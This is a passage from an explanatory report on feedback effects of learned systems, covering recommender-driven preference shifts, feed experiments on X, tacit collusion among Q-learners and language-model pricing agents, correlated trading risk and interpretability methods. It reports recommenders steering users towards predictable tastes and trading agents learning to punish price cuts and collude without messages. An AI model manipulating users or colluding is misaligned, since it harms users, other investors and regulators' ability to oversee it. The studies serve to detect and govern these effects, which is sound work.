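Hiding the incentive would not be enough to stop a system from changing its data. The click model in the earlier example doubled a reader's click rate through plain retraining, with no reward for doing so. Krueger and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them.

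### Estimating the shift before launch

Before releasing a new recommender, a company could instead try to measure how the system would change users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this with the company's existing records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose. They train a neural network on these records to infer each person's current preferences and predict the next choice, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. The network can then simulate users' responses to the new recommender, and the researchers can track how the simulated preferences change.

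They also needed a way to judge whether a shift is bad, so they named a few paths that preferences could take that seem safe, and flagged large departures from them. On one path, preferences stay as they were. On another, which they called natural preference shifts, preferences change as they would if the recommender picked items at random. For each path, they calculated how much a user with those preferences would have valued the items that the actual user chose.

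They tested the method on simulated users who started with similar tastes. In the simulation, users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

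The long-horizon recommender, trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction, achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards predictable tastes. The items users eventually chose had no value to them by their original standards. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Adding a penalty for unsafe shifts largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight.

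These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can observe. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network's estimates instead, the ranking of the two long-horizon recommenders stayed the same, but the gap between their total scores fell from 9.7 to 6.0. Most of the error came from rating the manipulative one too highly. A company relying on such estimates might therefore identify the worst systems but still underestimate their harm.

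The method has not been tested on real people, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded. Their idea of safety is also debatable. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender has moved away from their starting preferences, and the researchers accept that their approach will penalise some harmless changes. A random feed is also an odd model of how tastes develop naturally.

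### Do recommenders narrow what people consume?

Much of the evidence on this question also comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices with eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They varied the adoption rate, which is the chance that a simulated person picks from the recommended list instead of choosing unaided.

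They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person divides their consumption evenly among the items they have tried and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to a few. At the end of the two years, people with higher adoption rates generally spread their consumption more evenly, especially on Last.fm. Within each simulation, however, individual diversity fell month after month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the benefit is illusory and that the feedback loop reduces diversity over time.

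The simulation does show a decline, but recommendations may not be its cause. The slope was similar at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The rule for unaided choices may explain the decline. It draws 40% of a person's options from the items they already consume most and another 40% from the items most popular with everyone, so people would probably settle into habits without any recommender.

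The simulations are stronger evidence that recommenders can concentrate demand across a whole market. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for total Amazon purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Other recommenders had smaller effects, and there was little change on Last.fm.

### What happened when X users switched feeds

The best field evidence on lasting effects comes from a randomised experiment on X in the summer of 2023, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological feed of followed accounts, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching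 the algorithm on and switching it off.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes, higher = more conservative | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning on the algorithm moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who turned it on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Turning off the algorithm did not move opinions back.

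Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those follows also raised, by 9 percentage points, the share of posts from conservative accounts that the chronological feed would show them. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so they still saw much of the same content.

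This is consistent with a lasting effect, but the researchers inferred it by comparing two groups rather than by turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The groups had chosen their original feeds, and people who seek out a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than people who accept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule out the influence of unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control.

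Even if the effect lasts, the accounts people follow may be sustaining part of it. Someone who cleared their list of followed accounts might drift back to their earlier views, though the study did not test this. Follows also affect the algorithmic feed, because X's ranking favours original posts from followed accounts. When the feed prompts someone to follow an account, that account gains an advantage in their later feeds.

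*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a shorter experiment on X, which raised or lowered the amount of anti-democratic and hostile partisan content in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Participants who saw less of it felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Rates of reposting and favouriting did not change significantly, so a platform that tracked only those rates would have missed the effect.

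### Experiments that found little effect

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change reduced engagement and altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. The X results suggest caution in interpreting this finding, because an experiment that only switches an algorithm off cannot detect an effect that persists after the switch. The X results do not establish that Meta's feeds had changed anyone earlier, because the platforms and their algorithms differ.

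In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the common fear that recommendations lead people towards extreme views. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and varied how partisan its recommendations were. Four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants found no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is good evidence against rapid conversion by a string of videos, but the experiments were too short to show much about months of use. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also warned that academic experiments face practical limits on how small an effect they can detect.

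Platforms can follow many more people for much longer, and some of their experiments have found that users respond differently over time. Sigerson and colleagues describe one in which Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The early effect also reversed when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

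These experiments recorded how much people used the platforms, so they can't show whether anyone's tastes or opinions changed. People may simply have learned what to expect from the feed and adjusted how often they came back. The workshop's participants, most of whom work for platforms, considered such reversals rare. Among other evidence, they cite a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months may be too short to reveal a reversal like Facebook's, and platform experiments typically last three days to three months.

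## What happens when many learned systems meet in one market

The feedback loops described so far involve one system and the people or prices it acts on. In a market, the data a system learns from also depend on the actions of other learned systems, which may also be adapting. Together, these systems can harm other investors or their own owners, even though no system's objective or forecast includes the harm. For example, competing programs may learn to compete less, and similar programs may all sell at once.

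### Why two traders can earn more by buying less

Suppose two trading programs have data showing that a security is worth £12 more than the market expects. Every 1,000 units they buy in total raises the price they both pay by £1.

| | Units bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | £8 | £16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | £6 | £18,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | £7.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

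When each program buys 4,000 units, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the competitive outcome. A cartel would have both programs buy 3,000 units, which gives the largest total profit. The extra profit comes from the investors who sell to them. The price also ends up £6 below the true value instead of £4, so everyone else can learn less from it about what the security is worth.

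A program that competes while its rivals hold back gains £2,250 once. If this leads to two rounds of full competition, it then earns £2,000 less in each, so it would have earned more by holding back. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement, an outcome economists call tacit collusion.

### How Q-learning can arrive there

*Q-learning* is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action in each situation. After it takes action x in situation s, it updates that one entry:

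new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest value in the table for any action x′ in that situation. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profit counts, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest result, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

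Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and the table's value for an order of 3,000 units is £340,000. The order earns £18,000 and leads to a situation whose best action has a value of £350,000. The latest result is £18,000 + 0.95 × £350,000 = £350,500, and the estimate rises by 1% of the difference, to £340,105. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as training goes on.

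The table has no entry for the other trader. But that trader's orders affect both the profit and the next situation, so the table's values can come to depend on how the other trader responds.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether pricing programs punish a rival's price cut. They used a standard pricing game in which two firms, each run by a Q-learner, repeatedly set prices. Prices settled 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then copied the running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period. In the next period, the rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first firm lost money overall. A firm interested only in current profit would have matched between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut, so the programs had learned to punish undercutting, and they did so without exchanging messages.

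### Two routes to collusive profits in trading

Collusion is harder in financial markets because a trader sees prices but not who moved them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learners could still collude. Their simulated market trades a new short-lived security each round. Two Q-learners receive its true value and choose how much to trade. A noise trader places random orders, and a group of investors buys when the price is low and sells when it is high, regardless of news. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price, balancing the cost of holding the security against the risk of mispricing it.

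The outcome measure is the share of the possible cartel gain that the programs capture:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise and many investors who ignore news, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The percentage is modest because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more (£18,000 instead of £16,000, as the table above shows).

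In this setting the programs use a price-trigger strategy, in which they place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders, as punishment, after a strong one. Each program sees the previous round's price and true value. Early in training, while the other program trades at random, large orders are profitable, so both programs come to favour them. When both place large orders, profits shrink and the estimated values of those orders fall. Small orders eventually have the higher estimated value after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. They also produce another moderate price move, so the pattern sustains itself. After a strong price move, large orders remain the best choice.

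To test this explanation, Dou and colleagues added shocks to the random orders. A shock equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on the next round, but shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, although neither program had stopped colluding. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. They call this mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence", but describe it as pattern recognition rather than reasoning about a rival.

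When random orders dominate the price, neither program can tell from the price what the other did, so the trigger can't work. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity". If a large order coincides with random orders in the same direction, it loses a lot of money. The program then lowers its estimate of what that order earns and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low, as it did for the feed that never showed chess. If the order is lucky, the program repeats it and soon corrects the estimate. Luck affects the profits of large orders more, so both programs wrongly abandon them, and each benefits from the other's mistake.

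More noise weakens the price-trigger strategy but strengthens over-pruning, so profits are highest when noise is very low or very high. Giving more weight to future profits helps the price-trigger strategy and has little effect on over-pruning. Adding informed programs generally reduces the extra profit from both strategies.

Dou and colleagues found that prices became less informative and further from true values as collusion increased, however the collusion arose. The market also became less liquid, meaning an order of a given size moved the price more. In the low-noise case, each program earned about 54 units of profit per round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. The market maker broke even, so it would see little sign of a problem in its own accounts.

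Tran and Yu found over-pruning in a related market without those investors. Their Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, it gained 23% of a round's competitive profit, and the other program never reacted. The collusion disappeared when the researchers also updated the values of actions the programs hadn't taken. A better learner could therefore profit by undoing this kind of collusion, whereas price-trigger collusion discourages attempts to undo it.

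### Whether this happens outside simulations

The main objection is that the learning is very slow. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second, that is between about eight months and almost 1,600 years. The rules of the simulated market stay fixed throughout, while a real market would change many times.

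Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. This answers the point about speed but raises the question of whom the programs train against. Two rival firms would normally train theirs separately. Tran and Yu show that the training opponent affects what a model learns. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, in the pricing game. Trained against copies of itself, the model learned a fixed markup near the competitive price and ignored its rival. Against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Against one that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts.

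Mixing types of system can also break the pattern. In an experiment described in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it wanted to encourage cooperation. The Q-learner it faced kept jumping between prices, so the two never settled at high prices, and the language model eventually cut its own to 1.51. However, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that, in simulated auctions with five buyers and five sellers, sellers running different language models were not always less prone to collude than sellers running the same one.

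The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied after pricing software became widely available there. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted the software. This is consistent with the programs softening competition, since software that only improved demand forecasts should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. But the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't see whether the programs punished price cuts, had stopped trying low prices, or followed rules that people had written.

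For securities, the simulations show that collusive profits are possible under stated conditions, but not how common they are. The over-pruning result probably carries over more easily because it doesn't require programs to learn each other's responses, but firms have an obvious incentive to fix over-pruning.

### Learners that run for the exit together

Coordination among learners can also hurt the learners themselves. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1. If W investors withdraw, staying pays

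2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry, which falls on those who stay. Below θ = 0.5, everyone should withdraw. Above 0.77, everyone should stay whatever the others do. In between, the best choice depends on the others. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do.

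The researchers ran this game with 30 Q-learners and then with 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, all given the same instructions. The Q-learners coordinated almost perfectly, switching together from withdrawing to staying at about θ = 0.56. The copies of R1 split between withdrawing and staying at middle values of θ. In their written reasoning, some predicted that the rest would stay, some assumed the worst, and some treated both outcomes as equally likely.

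The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund pays out. The average payoffs stayed the same, and so did the language models' choices. But the Q-learners now withdrew together even when θ was above 0.77, where staying was better on average whatever the others did. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate of that value by a tenth, so five in a row would push it below 1. The chance of five straight defaults is only about 1 in 3,000, but each level of θ comes up about 20,000 times in training. After such a run, the learner mostly withdraws, so it rarely receives the payoffs that would correct its estimate.

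In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the same researchers contrast this "lose-lose" result with collusion, in which the programs gain at others' expense. They compared only one language model with one simple kind of Q-learner, so the result may not hold for other language models or Q-learners. It does show that identical software can produce different actions, and that programs can join the same run without sharing software or messages.

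### When similar systems sell at the same time

Learned systems that are similar can cause trouble in a market even if they don't learn from each other. Suppose 100 firms each use a program that sells on 5% of days. If the programs decide independently, about five firms sell on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more do is well below one in a million. If all 100 use the same model and the same data, they all sell on the same 5% of days. Each firm's records look the same in both cases, so a supervisor who tested the programs one at a time couldn't tell the two markets apart.

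Real firms lie somewhere between these extremes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains why even partial similarity matters. Markets can set sensible prices even when traders are naive because the traders' errors tend to cancel out, but this depends on the errors being independent. Systems trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors. The crowded trades that Sury blamed for funds' losses in the summer of 2025 are a milder example.

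Small differences in information can reduce the problem. When Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different, noisy reading of θ and removed the default risk, the Q-learners no longer all made the same choice near the switching point, although more withdrew than theory predicts. The language models became easier to predict, because each could treat its own reading as a guide to what the others had seen.

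The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated trading can spread a shock, though it predates most of the systems discussed here. Staff of the two main American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to the executive summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main share indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of the crash, then fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

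Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"* reports that a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4 billion, at 2:32 pm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. At that rate, the market must have traded roughly 42,000 contracts a minute on average.

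High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first, according to CNNMoney (2010), but trading volume rose and the program responded by selling faster. The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Relying on that correlation is often reasonable, but when traders pass the same contracts among themselves, each resale adds to volume without adding a lasting buyer. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, then spread the disruption to other venues. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

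The crash shows that a program can follow its instructions exactly and still help cause a result that isn't in them. It is not evidence about learned systems or about firms using similar models, because the selling program followed a fixed rule, as did most trading algorithms of the time.

### What central banks know

Official bodies have described the risk of similar AI systems more than they have measured it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a report from the same year by a scientific committee advising the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The report covers how AI could interact with sources of systemic risk. AFM lists correlated models and common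 data sources among the market's structural weaknesses. The European Central Bank published Anand and colleagues' work, which presents their own views rather than the bank's.

Firms' AI systems could become even more alike if a few suppliers provide most of the tools. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, name the market structure of AI analytics as one of the ways AI could undermine stability. A supervisor would need to know which firms use which models and data, but this information is scarce. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, said in November 2024 that the lack of consistent data on AI use made it hard to monitor these weaknesses (quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability*, 2024).

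### Tests and laws built for single actors

Supervisors could test systems together instead, but watching prices and profits would not be enough. Tran and Yu paired each trained language model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a copycat and models trained against an undercutter both earned about 96% of the possible extra profit from collusion. Only those trained against the undercutter answered a forced price cut with one of their own, and the forced cut lost money in only four of nine training runs. The pairs trained against a copycat kept prices high even though either firm could have gained by cutting. To tell these cases apart, Tran and Yu had to run the market twice, with and without the cut. Outsiders can't do that with real firms' programs unless the firms give them access.

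The difference matters for the law. Dou and colleagues point out that regulators look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent when enforcing rules against collusion, and the programs in the study had neither. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), by the investor and writer Aaron Brown, objects to calling this collusion and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection is persuasive for over-pruning, and Tran and Yu also reserve the word for cases in which someone would punish a defector. But investors on the other side of the trades lose money in both cases, so the definition alone doesn't determine whether regulators should act.

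The written reasoning that language models leave is poor evidence of intent. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. Messages between agents are more useful as evidence. Sellers in the simulated auctions colluded significantly more when they could communicate, and their messages would give investigators a record to examine.

AFM maintains that firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex they are. This avoids having to find intent in a program, and suits cases like AFM's spoofing example, which involves only one firm's program. It is harder to apply to over-pruning. A firm that examined its own program would find that it traded too cautiously and missed profits, which looks like a flaw rather than misconduct. Other investors are harmed only because its competitor's program has the same flaw.

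## What interpretation can and cannot reveal

A firm that examines its own trading program may find either of two problems that Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so numerous, complex and entangled that people can't follow them, and *nonintuitive* when people can follow the rules but can't sensibly explain why the statistical relations behind them hold. Selbst and Barocas think that both the laws that require explanations and the technical tools that provide them deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

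### Readable rules with no known reason

A simple test of a model's inscrutability is whether a person can run it in their head. This is easier when the model has few inputs, when each input always pushes the output in the same direction, and when equal changes in an input have equal effects. The weighted sum in X's feed does well on this test except that it has many inputs, while the network that predicts the reactions fails completely.

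Selbst and Barocas illustrate a nonintuitive rule with an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which a marketer chooses which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Anyone can read that rule, so simplifying it would not help. The first umbrella seller's program is just as readable and seems just as odd until someone thinks of the clouds.

Selbst and Barocas point out that requiring a model to be causal doesn't guarantee that people will understand the relations it finds, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. They add that the only advantage of a causal model in such cases would be more reliable predictions, but causal models also predict the effects of interventions.

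A plausible explanation can also make a false pattern more convincing. The best of 1,000 worthless trading rules might be to buy after three days of falling prices, and a trader could easily think of a reason for it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want overseers to examine records of how people built a model, including the options they rejected. Such records are essential for a trading rule because the rule itself doesn't show how many others the researchers tried.

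### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

*Feature attribution* is a method that divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. A common version uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. For a model with a set N of n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

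The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have a baseline value, such as zero. The formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output when input i is added. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

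Suppose a model forecasts whether an airline's shares will fall, and two data suppliers each give it a score from 0 to 1 for how sharply oil prices rose the day before. In the past data, the two scores, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. Training could produce f = x₁ or f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which make the same predictions on every past day. The calculation for a day when both scores are 1, with a baseline of 0, is as follows.

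| | f = x₁ | f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither score | 0 | 0 |
| Output with x₁ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for x₁ | ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1 | ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Credit for x₂ | ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0 | ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |

The credits correctly describe the two functions, and an engineer would want to know them. For example, if the first supplier's data froze at 0 on a day when oil rose sharply, f = x₁ would output 0 and the average would output 0.5. But the difference in credit reveals nothing about oil or airlines, because the two models fit the same data equally well.

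Calculating these credits requires running the model on inputs where the two scores disagree, which they have never done. Another version of the method fills in each missing input with its expected value given the known ones. Knowing one score is then enough to fill in the other, so each score gets a credit of 0.5 in both models. This version stays close to the data, but it gives half the credit to an input that f = x₁ never uses. Readers of an attribution therefore need to know which version produced it.

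Exact Shapley values also become hard to compute as inputs are added, because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Twenty inputs have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Small changes that would have changed the output

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if their income had been £2,000 higher. The applicant can understand this explanation without knowing how the rest of the model works.

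Like attribution, a counterfactual explanation describes the fitted function. Suppose the airline program sells whenever f is at least 0.7, and both scores are 1. If f = x₁, the program would have kept the shares had the first score been below 0.7. If f is the average of the two scores, the first score would have had to be below 0.4, with the second still at 1. But if the two scores fall together, as they always have, both models stop selling once the scores drop below 0.7.

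The usefulness of a counterfactual explanation depends on what the person wants to change. A reader might learn that a post would not be in their feed if they hadn't replied to its author last week. They can act on this if they only want a different feed. The umbrella program would have forecast 12 sales instead of 40 if sunglasses had sold well, but a seller who discounts sunglasses will not change the weather that drives umbrella sales.

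### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use that readable explanation in place of the model. An explanation that matches only most of the time is sometimes false, and its readers can't tell when. The decision trees that Breiman's money manager showed to clients had this weakness.

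The mismatch is worse for a neural network that forecasts returns from pictures of price charts. In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a simpler approximation, built from the underlying price and volume data, explained less than half of the variation in the network's forecasts.

Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start, such as small decision trees or short scoring systems. If many different models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), some of them may be simple enough to read. She argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

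Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share her distrust of after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold". But they warn that a readable model may be less accurate, and they want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly. In trading, even a tiny loss of accuracy can matter. If the coin-toss system from the discussion of trading were right 50.5% of the time instead of 51%, its expected profit would fall from 2p a bet to 1p, and a trading cost of 1p a bet would wipe that out.

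Chen and colleagues recently tested the trade-off in finance. Their system converts a chart of a share's past 20 trading days into a list of 384 numbers, finds the 1,000 past charts with the most similar lists, and forecasts the share's return by averaging the returns over the five days after those charts. A person can look up every chart behind a forecast. From 2001 to 2025, a portfolio based on these forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 6.37 before trading costs, compared with 4.46 for the opaque chart-reading network. When the portfolios gave more weight to larger companies, the ratios were 2.38 and 1.82.

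In this case, making forecasts traceable did not reduce accuracy. But the system is only partly readable, because a neural network determines which charts count as similar. With a version of that network trained only on ordinary pictures, the system had a Sharpe ratio of 2.81, well below the opaque model's. It outperformed the opaque model only after the researchers trained the network to treat charts as similar when similar returns followed them, so the improvement came from the part that people can't read.

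### Rewriting a recommender's internal lists

Recommenders are harder to interpret because their inputs may be long histories of clicks, and a list of the clicks that mattered most would not show how the network combines them. Researchers have therefore tried to interpret the numbers a recommender computes internally. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to name. *Interpret the Internal States of Recommendation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper, was an early example.

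If x is the recommender's list for one person, the autoencoder encodes it as a longer list h and then rebuilds the original as x̂:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

Training sets the numbers in W, b, W′ and b′, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and each column of W′ is the direction in which that feature moves the rebuilt list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + …)

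The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the list. The second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any one person. A higher λ gives fewer active features and usually larger errors. A *TopK* autoencoder limits activity more directly by keeping the k largest features and setting the rest to zero.

Suppose a person's list is (0.6, 0.8) and the autoencoder has directions for gardening (1, 0), cookery (0, 1) and growing herbs (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the list exactly with 0.6 of gardening and 0.8 of cookery, at a penalty of 1.4λ, or with 1 of growing herbs, at a penalty of λ. Training favours the second description because it is shorter, even if the person bought a lawnmower and a saucepan rather than anything for growing herbs.

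### How features get their names

An autoencoder produces features without names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) named theirs by comparing them with film genres. They trained a small transformer on MovieLens-20M, a public collection of film ratings, to predict the next film in a person's history. The transformer received no titles or genres. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activity of one of the transformer's layers and measured how strongly each feature's activity correlated with each genre.

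The best feature for horror had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre, compared with 0.64 for science fiction and only 0.29 for crime. The average across genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single numbers in the original layer. Some features matched groups that aren't in the genre list, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s.

Other researchers have taken feature names from different sources. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used tags that viewers had given to films, such as "Quentin Tarantino". In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4.5 the items that most activated each feature and asked it for a common theme. In one of their models, all fifty films that most activated the horror feature were horror films, but only 60% of the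 top fifty for the action feature were action films.

Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly can overstate what it covers. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' experiment, the best action feature was active for only 44% of action films. Although the description is called sparse, about 102 of its 2,048 features were active at once on average, more than the 64 numbers in the original layer.

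### Checking features against a known answer

Nobody knows the correct features for a real recommender, so for *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon created data with known features. They defined 75 types of shopper, such as dog lovers and new parents, gave each of 100,000 imaginary people a mix of two to six types, and had a language model write matching purchase histories. They then trained a transformer recommender on the histories and an autoencoder on the transformer's lists.

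The autoencoder found directions close to those of 73 of the 75 types, but it was less successful at recovering each person's mix. The average similarity between the recovered mix and the true one was 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. The best possible linear method reached 0.78, and FastICA, an older statistical method, reached 0.53. In a simpler version of the test, the autoencoder often split one type across several features. The typical feature's correlation with its best-matching type was only about 0.35, and merging similar features raised this to about 0.70. Someone who used one feature to find all the dog lovers would therefore miss many of them.

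This test assumes that people are mixtures of a few types, because the researchers constructed them that way. With real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues could only check whether the named features helped them find groups of people from a written description. The autoencoder did this about as well on film ratings as K-means, a much older method that sorts people into clusters. It did better on the purchases of 5,027 Americans, where the people it ranked highest for having had a baby or moved house were 5.3 times as likely as average to have reported the event, compared with 4.3 times for K-means. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that this ability is also a privacy risk, since it makes sensitive facts easier to infer from a company's stored lists.

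### What the shorter description costs

If an autoencoder's description omits information that the recommender needs, recommendations based on the rebuilt list will be worse. Researchers usually measure this with nDCG, a score that is higher when items a person chose appear near the top of the ranking. The table also includes an experiment on recommenders for films, beer and restaurants, reported in *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026).

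| Experiment | Features active at once | Share of original nDCG kept |
|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues, films | about 102 | 98% |
| | 29 | 95% |
| | 9 | 87% |
| | 3 | 58% |
| Spišák and colleagues, films | 32 | 94% |
| | 8 | 87% |
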